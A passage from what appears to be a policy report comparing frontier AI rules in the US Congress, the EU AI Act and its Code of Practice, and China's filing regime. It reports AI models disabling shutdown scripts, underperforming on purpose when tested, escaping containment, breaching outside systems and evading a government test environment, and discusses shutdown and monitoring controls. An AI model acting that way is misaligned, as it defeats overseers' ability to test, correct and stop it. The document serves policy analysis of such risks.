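ARI, which had campaigned against the June draft, gave the new bill a mixed verdict in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and remains there.

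### Off switches, assigned testers and hazard levels

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, presented their AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to shut down, suspend or slow their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

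Possible triggers include a model hiding its abilities or evading a shutdown order, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage. Fines could reach $20 million a day. At that rate, a company at the revenue threshold would owe a year's AI revenue after 25 days. A $1 million fine under SB 53 would be 0.2% of that revenue.

This is a conditional limit, and it has most of the parts it needs. Lieu also wanted a "clear authority and process" after the White House's abrupt action against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June. But a shutdown order works only on computers the developer controls, so it would not reach downloaded open models or copies that a model or a thief had moved elsewhere. Some of the triggers also depend on the company noticing, and admitting, that its model had deceived it.

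A proposal from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would act earlier. As Kornbluh, a former US ambassador who supports it, describes the plan, testers assigned by the government would check a model before its release or broad internal use. Assigning the testers would stop developers from choosing a lenient auditor. Testing before internal use also matters because some dangers, such as recursive self-improvement, can arise inside the company. Developers would have to report safety incidents and would be liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen, with steeper penalties for wilful violations. States could add to the federal rules, which meets Carson's objection but gives up the uniformity that many supporters of a single standard want most.

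Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has proposed a framework based on how governments handle pathogens and nuclear material. Laboratories that study the deadliest viruses work at the highest of four biosafety levels, each with its own required precautions. Kelly would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define similar levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would have six months to publish the levels and the safeguards for each. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks would be liable for the results.

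Six months looks optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because its main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. Kelly's levels have the same problem. Biologists can identify a virus and look up its level, but evaluators have to measure a model's abilities afresh each time, and those abilities can change when somebody gives the model better tools.

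Other members would leave more to the courts. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A week later Trahan released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Liability doesn't require a new regulator or an agreed test, but it applies after the harm. A court would also still have to decide what a careful developer would have done, which is easier when a safety standard exists.

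### Why none of them has passed

On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill for mandatory safety reviews, by unanimous consent. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas did. Warner promised to keep trying, and the Senate did pass two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The AI bill could still have gone through committee, but Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the technology legislation, and he had championed the 2025 moratorium on state laws.

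Committee chairs decide which bills get a vote. The chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee did not expect a vote on an AI bill before 2027, according to the New York Times, as cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Lieu's bill had not attracted enough interest even after the July hacking incident.

Senators negotiating a broader bill could not agree on its contents. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that in mid-September negotiators from both parties were working on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state AI laws. The draft would have combined federal control over model releases with the preemption that the industry wanted in exchange. But Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had already reported that the senators were divided over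 how far to go, and by the end of the month the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported doubt that the group could even introduce a bill before the election.

Industry opposition is part of the explanation, though companies differ. OpenAI, for example, accepted audits and evaluations in principle in its blueprint. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* attributed the June draft's poor prospects to opposition from some in industry and from members of Congress, including leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the commission as saying the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the moment. Opponents therefore disagreed about whether the draft's modest safety rules and three years of preemption were too much regulation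 or too little.

Preemption of state laws seems to be the hardest obstacle. If Congress does nothing, supporters of regulation keep the state laws and can hope for stricter ones, so they have good reason to refuse a weak federal standard. Companies that dislike the state laws need Congress to act, but many of their allies there don't want the federal regulation that would win enough Democratic votes to pass preemption.

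### What the November election changes

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Democrats won the midterm elections and are set to hold both chambers from January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new majority will choose the committee chairs, so Cruz and the House chairman will lose control of the agenda. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Senate Commerce, published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October.

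Hearings and committee votes on safety bills are therefore much more likely, but a law still needs Republican support. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and any senator can block a request for unanimous consent. Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard could follow. Democrats can now demand stronger safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws, while the president can refuse to sign a bill that leaves those laws in place.

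## What does EU law require of the most capable models?

The European Union's AI Act has imposed safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models since 2 August 2025, while the US Congress has failed to pass a statute with such duties. Developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They do not need anyone's approval before a release, and the Act does not limit how much or how fast they may train. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these models through its AI Office and has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

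Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI. The Commission proposed it in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, to deal with uses like facial recognition, as Parekh recounts. Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, and its duties apply to a model regardless of how it is used.

### How a model comes to pose "systemic risk"

The European Commission regards a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. All companies that develop such models and put them on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The safety duties apply only to models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as one that comes with the most advanced capabilities, could seriously affect the EU market or society as a whole, and can spread through the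 many products that rely on one model.

According to the consolidated legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An annex lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of users. A very capable model trained on less than 10^25 FLOP can therefore still fall under the rules, though the Commission has to identify it first.

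The threshold is meant to capture the most advanced current models. Only a few companies were making such models when the European Commission published *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission can raise or lower it, whereas the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress would let the Commerce Department only raise that bill's threshold. The EU figure was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

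Under Article 52, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that its model will meet it. Providers usually learn this before they meet the threshold. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, cites a recital on this point: companies allocate computing power long before a training run, so they should know in advance. The model from the first section, for example, would use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP over a 19-week run and pass 10^25 a little over five weeks in. Its developer would have planned the whole run before training began, so the two weeks would start at the planning stage. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before it goes on sale.

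The provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law-firm blog, reports that under the Commission's guidelines this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A model whose training used 10^25 FLOP inefficiently might qualify. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the decision.

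### The four duties

Article 55 sets out what providers of these models must do.

1. **Evaluation.** The provider tests the model with standardised, up-to-date methods. This includes documented adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
2. **Risk mitigation.** The provider assesses and reduces systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development as well as from its sale and use.
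3. **Incident reporting.** The provider keeps track of serious incidents and reports them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay".
4. **Security.** The provider maintains adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

These duties are binding but vague. A company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether security is "adequate", and the Act lists no tests that a model must pass.

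### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

The Commission invited independent experts to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. The code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk and turns the four duties into a sequence of steps.

Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, a company that signs writes a safety and security framework, which describes how it will judge and manage risk. It then identifies the risks the model might pose. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company analyses each risk by testing the model and by modelling how harm could occur. It normally also brings in independent outside evaluators, but need not if the model is similar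 to one already shown to be safe or if the company cannot find anyone qualified.

Next the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. Its framework must define risk tiers in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and specify which are acceptable. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. This is a conditional limit on development, as defined in the first section, and the closest the EU's rules come to a pacing commitment. However, the company chooses the tiers, runs the tests and decides whether its model has reached an unacceptable tier. The Commission can object that a framework is too lax, but it does not set the threshold itself.

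The company writes up its reasoning in a model report, which it must give to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The Commission may therefore not receive the case for a model's safety until launch day, even if it has known for months that the model was coming.

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own parameters to an outside computer. The Code is broader than California's SB 53 on this point.

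Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Article 55 still binds both companies, but Meta has made no promise under the Code to stop developing a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

### The Commission's powers and what it has done with them

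On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have the provider withdraw or recall it. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, hundreds of times the highest fine under SB 53. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that refusing a request for information is an offence in itself.

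Before August, the Commission could examine a model only if its developer agreed. In spring 2026, European officials wanted to see Anthropic's Mythos because of its hacking ability and waited months for access. According to IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, Anthropic declined a meeting on Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. At about the same time, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model.

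A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how the Commission may use the stronger powers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how a provider must give technical access to its model, and it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must open proceedings, share its preliminary findings, and let the provider see the file and reply in writing. These steps take time, so a fine is poorly suited to a danger that is developing in days.

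The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and use its formal powers if these fail. But the Office used the mildest of those powers only three weeks after gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that on 24 August it sent providers a "simple request for information", with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* confirms that this was the first use of the new powers and that the questions also covered copyright.

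After OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face, among other incidents, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific requests. It asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In early December it was still assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

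So far the Commission has announced no compulsory evaluation, fine, restriction or recall. On 11 September, however, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases" it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this threat new because Regnier was talking about actual incidents.

### How far the Act reaches before release

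The Act is weakest before a model is released. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as planned testing of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, so a model escaping from a laboratory would hardly count.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption settles the matter. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He considers it a stretch to claim that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model got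 out and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

Scannell's reading fits the words of the exemption better, but the Commission's reading has support beyond its virus analogy. Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks that stem from a model's development, and it would be odd to exempt all of the work that creates those risks. A recital also exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot create duties by themselves, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give this one.

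Even on the Commission's view, the Act would apply only after an escape, so it would not give the AI Office a reason to inspect a laboratory where everything seemed to be under control.

The Code goes further into how models are developed. Signatories agree to manage risk over a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release, and to carry out lighter evaluations at set points, such as after a certain amount of training compute. They must protect the model's parameters from theft throughout. The Code also addresses recursive self-improvement. The model report must describe how the company has used the model so far, including any use in developing other models, and the Code lists autonomous improvement of AI as a source of loss of control.

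The gap remains because the report is due at release. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it for AI research inside the company until October, and then releases its successor in Europe. If the January model never goes on the EU market, the developer is not a "provider" of that model under the Act and does not have to report on it. The Commission would receive a report only on the successor. The Act treats a company's own use of an AI system in the Union as putting it into service, but the leading developers do most of their research in the United States.

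### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In summer 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. News reports about Europe "delaying the AI Act" refer mostly to the rules on high-risk systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit or border control. The package did not change the rules on models with systemic risk, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*.

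| Rules | Original date | Date as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, in force |
| Commission's powers over those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, in force |
| Compliance of general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems, by use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
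| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026, in force |

The new dates come from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The extra time for older general-purpose models matters less over time, because developers replace their leading models often and few released before August 2025 are still among the most capable.

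### Who does the checking

Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that the AI Office had about 140 staff earlier in 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That seems enough to question a handful of companies closely, but it is very few people to repeat those companies' tests, especially as new frontier models now appear every few weeks.

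The Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026, which supplies some of the missing expertise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chairs it, and its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most members have other jobs, and they serve for two years at a time. The panel can't order a company to do anything, but by a simple majority it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model. An alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, recursive self-improvement and how to monitor models, and it has since contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

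The AI Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and a secure channel for whistleblowers. The channel costs little and may prove valuable, since much of what the Commission wants to know happens inside companies. In an open letter to EU leaders (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complained that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify how much compute a company has used and what its evaluations found. The complaint is fair, because until the Commission uses its power to inspect models, a developer's report is most of the evidence it has.

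### Does the Act burden Europe while others build the models?

European companies including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz have warned that the Act could make Europe less competitive in advanced AI, The Decision Magazine reports. French President Emmanuel Macron argued in 2025 that if the United States and China have all the leading AI companies, Europe may have the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate. The Commission was still weighing the cost of tougher rules in September 2026.

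Supporters of the Act reply that it binds any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The systemic-risk duties fall mainly on American developers, because few European companies train models that large. A manufacturer that adapts someone else's model does not usually take on the provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes a provider only if modifying the model takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than an ordinary business would use for fine-tuning. The open letter also argues that full enforcement would benefit European companies.

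The reply about cost is convincing for the rules in this chapter, although Mistral, the French developer, has the same duties as its much richer American rivals whenever its models cross the threshold. The reply is less convincing for the high-risk rules, which apply to many more European businesses. The Omnibus has given those businesses more time to comply.

Macron's worry about influence is harder to answer. The Commission's strongest sanction is to close the EU market, which developers want because it is large and rich. Developers could also delay releasing their newest models in Europe, leaving European businesses without tools that their competitors had. A recall would stop sales of a model in the EU, but its developer could still sell it in America and train the next one.

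## What does China require of AI developers?

China requires companies to assess a generative AI service and file it with the government before they open it to the public. Neither the United States nor the European Union has such a step for chatbots in general. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, runs the process. Whether a company must file depends on the service's ability to influence the public, not on how much compute was used to train the model. A company must therefore file a modest chatbot with a large audience, but not a far more capable model that only its own researchers use.

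### The steps before a public launch

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there are exempt, so the Measures don't cover training or internal use, much as the EU's AI Act doesn't cover research before release. But a developer that later launches a service must answer for how it gathered its training data, and records of this are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the technical requirements as practical detail that supports the Measures, which govern services directly.

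A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Officials read this phrase broadly enough to include most public chatbots. The company does the assessment itself or hires an outside firm, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which passes them to the national office. Legally this is a filing, not a licence, but in practice companies wait for the CAC to accept it before they launch. A company that builds a product on somebody else's filed model goes through a less demanding registration.

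These providers also have to enter their algorithms in a registry within ten working days of starting the service. The registry dates from 2022, when the CAC was mainly concerned with software that recommends news and videos. Each entry describes the algorithm's type and purpose and includes the company's own assessment of it. The registry lets officials see what companies are running, but it does not set a standard that the algorithms must meet.

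Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, the accompanying standard specifies the format of visible labels and of hidden labels in a file's metadata.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Officials can cite it as a basis for further rules, but it places no specific duty on developers.

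### What the assessment tests

The most detailed requirements are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the filing process. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

The first requirements concern training data. Before collecting data from a source such as a website, the provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. The provider must check again after collecting the data, and even if the source passes, it must filter the data before training on it. The standard also bars people from reviewing labels for a task they helped label, and it requires at least one reviewer to approve every item of safety data.

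At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 types of risk in the standard's appendix, so a service could pass a test of 1,000 answers with 100 bad ones. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that clearly try to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others, so a developer can't pass by building a model that refuses everything difficult. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the test bank must have at least 2,000 questions and the keyword list at least 10,000 entries.

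The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, published a forerunner of this standard in 2024. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* also had 31 risks, in five groups:

| Group of risks in the 2024 document | Number of risks | Minimum test questions for each |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 |
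| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial wrongs, such as breach of copyright | 5 | 20 |
| Harm to individuals' health, reputation or privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers | 2 | 20 |

The first group includes terrorism and pornography as well as subversion and separatism, so strictly political content accounts for less than a quarter of the risks. The document also has separate guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history.

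China's requirements hardly cover dangerous abilities. Providers were asked in the 2024 document to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for misuse of AI to make malware or biological or chemical weapons, but the document set no test or pass mark for these dangers. A 90% pass mark would be useless for them anyway, because a model that gave working instructions for a pathogen in one answer out of ten thousand would still be dangerous.

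### How binding each document is

The prefix of a Chinese national standard's number shows whether the standard is mandatory ("GB") or recommended ("GB/T").

| Document | Status | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding regulation | Orders to correct the fault, then suspension of the service |
| GB 45438-2025, on labelling | Mandatory standard | Penalties under the labelling rules |
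| GB/T 45654-2025, on the safety of generative AI services | Recommended standard | No direct penalty, but trouble with its filing |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | Guidance | No direct penalty, though regulators may use it to judge the company |

A recommended standard therefore matters most to a company that needs the CAC to accept its filing. It is less clear how closely companies follow the standard once a service is running. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that companies rushing to develop new models will heed such guidelines. CSET also finds that TC260, the standards body, has become less transparent. For example, the government issued the 2025 safety standard in April but did not post it on TC260's website until the end of June.

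China's regulators have begun to write separate guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Guidelines from May 2026 call on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions.

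### Catastrophic risk in the governance framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers the dangers that the filing tests mostly omit. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The first version included a loss-of-control scenario, in which a future AI obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for power.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, added a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence to the start of the scenario. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes several other additions. TC260 warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material about them out of training data. It wanted people to retain the final decision at critical stages of an AI system's operation,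 with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also discussed the risks of open models, which many Chinese companies release, but its remedy was better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

A circuit breaker could serve as a conditional limit, but the framework is only guidance, so it cannot require a company to install or use one.

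TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, treats some of these dangers as current. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. An appendix sets out how to manage the risks of agents. The preface says AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend through recursive self-improvement, and TC260 urges people to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

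TC260 does not propose slowing AI development in response. Its first principle still makes promoting innovation in AI the "first priority", and it recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products and make mistakes under supervision. It commits only to studying common guidelines for catastrophic risks. It also lists the loss of foreign chips and software through export controls as a safety risk, which suggests that it sees having less computing power as part of the danger.

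The framework can still affect companies. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that it is not mandatory but gives regulators a "ruler" for measuring companies (Hangzhou Net, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). It can also lead to formal standards quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that within four months of releasing the first framework, TC260 produced a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and that ten days after releasing the second, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

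Testing is the weaker part. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September that China still needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), which carries his remarks, also quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies on the intended system, in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks.

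### Plans for a national AI law

China has no comprehensive AI law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, told a news conference that the country would speed up work on one. The commission also wants faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

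The life-cycle standards could bring the biggest change for frontier developers, because they might cover training and internal use, which the Interim Measures do not. Their effect will depend largely on whether they are mandatory, which is unclear from Wang's reported remarks.

The process may also be slow. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no law followed. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised only to speed up research on AI legislation. Scholars have also written drafts, including one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 2023, one from a group of law professors in 2024, and one from Zhejiang University in October 2026. The government can borrow from these drafts but is not bound by them.

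### The security minister's warning

In an essay published in a government outlet on 13 September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He called for stronger AI security in all areas. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Chen also saw cyberattacks and biased information as a threat to the Communist Party, and discussed AI's effect on military competition.

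Chen's ministry handles counterintelligence, and his essay is good evidence of what it fears. The essay is mainly about what foreign models could do to China, rather than the risk that a Chinese company could lose control of its own model. The foreign threat gives China a reason to develop strong defensive AI as well as a reason for caution. Chen's warning did not make his government more willing to slow down, since the Foreign Ministry dismissed the American companies' proposal to do so as "fearmongering".

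### The *Qiushi* essay

Two months later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a stronger warning. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

This warning takes up one sentence of a long essay on global governance. The same paragraph covers deepfakes of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest of the essay is about poor countries' lack of access to AI and the harm that Qing Yuan attributes to export controls. Qing Yuan also complains of the "pacing problem" in its older sense, and proposes making governance faster, with better tools for finding and responding to risks, while leaving industry "reasonable"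 room to experiment.

*Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that Matt Sheehan calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

Parts of the essay clearly reflect policy. President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", and both Framework 3.0 and the essay repeat the phrase. The essay's sentence on human survival has less basis in policy, but Framework 3.0 does call for timely action against risks to human survival, and an expert commentary on the CAC's website had discussed the same danger after version 2.0. The essay looks like a more forceful statement of a concern that Chinese regulators already had. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing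 intends to restrict development, because neither Qing Yuan nor the regulators propose doing so.

### Do the rules restrain frontier development?

Many foreign analysts think China's binding rules exist mainly to control content. CSET reads the generative AI standards as a response to leaders' worries that AI will produce material the Party finds objectionable. Sheehan and Singer call control of politically sensitive content the "core driver" of the binding rules up to 2025, and say privacy, discrimination and jobs mattered less. They also judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, says Beijing has a more immediate fear of people using AI to tear society apart than of a rogue agent doing so.

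Others see more preparation for frontier risks. The Straits Times' earlier news report argues that the authorities take the possibility of AI escaping human oversight seriously enough to plan for it, citing the frameworks and the guidelines on agents as evidence. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, which would explain why they write about extreme risks without wanting to stop AI development.

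Both readings are partly right because they rest on different documents. The concern about loss of control appears mostly in guidance, while the rules that can keep a product off the market mostly govern the content it shows users. The filing process can delay a public launch in China, and the training data rules add work, but neither limits the size of a training run or what a model may do inside the company. The definition of a provider also fits a company offering a chatbot or a paid interface better than one releasing an open model.

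According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The Interim Measures would not require either company to tell the government about such work before it had a public service to launch. The filing tests also do not cover the kind of behaviour that worries TC260. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government testing environment. A test that samples a chatbot's answers would be unlikely to reveal that ability.

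China could still turn to frontier risks faster than a country without a filing system. Companies already submit test results to the CAC and wait for its acceptance, so it could add tests for hacking or weapons knowledge without creating a new regulator. It would need evaluators able to run those tests, and Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's evaluation system for frontier risks lagged behind America's. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, so the CAC would also need a way to pick out the few that warrant these tests. It currently selects services by whether they can sway public opinion, which would not identify those models.

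## What have Britain and other countries adopted?

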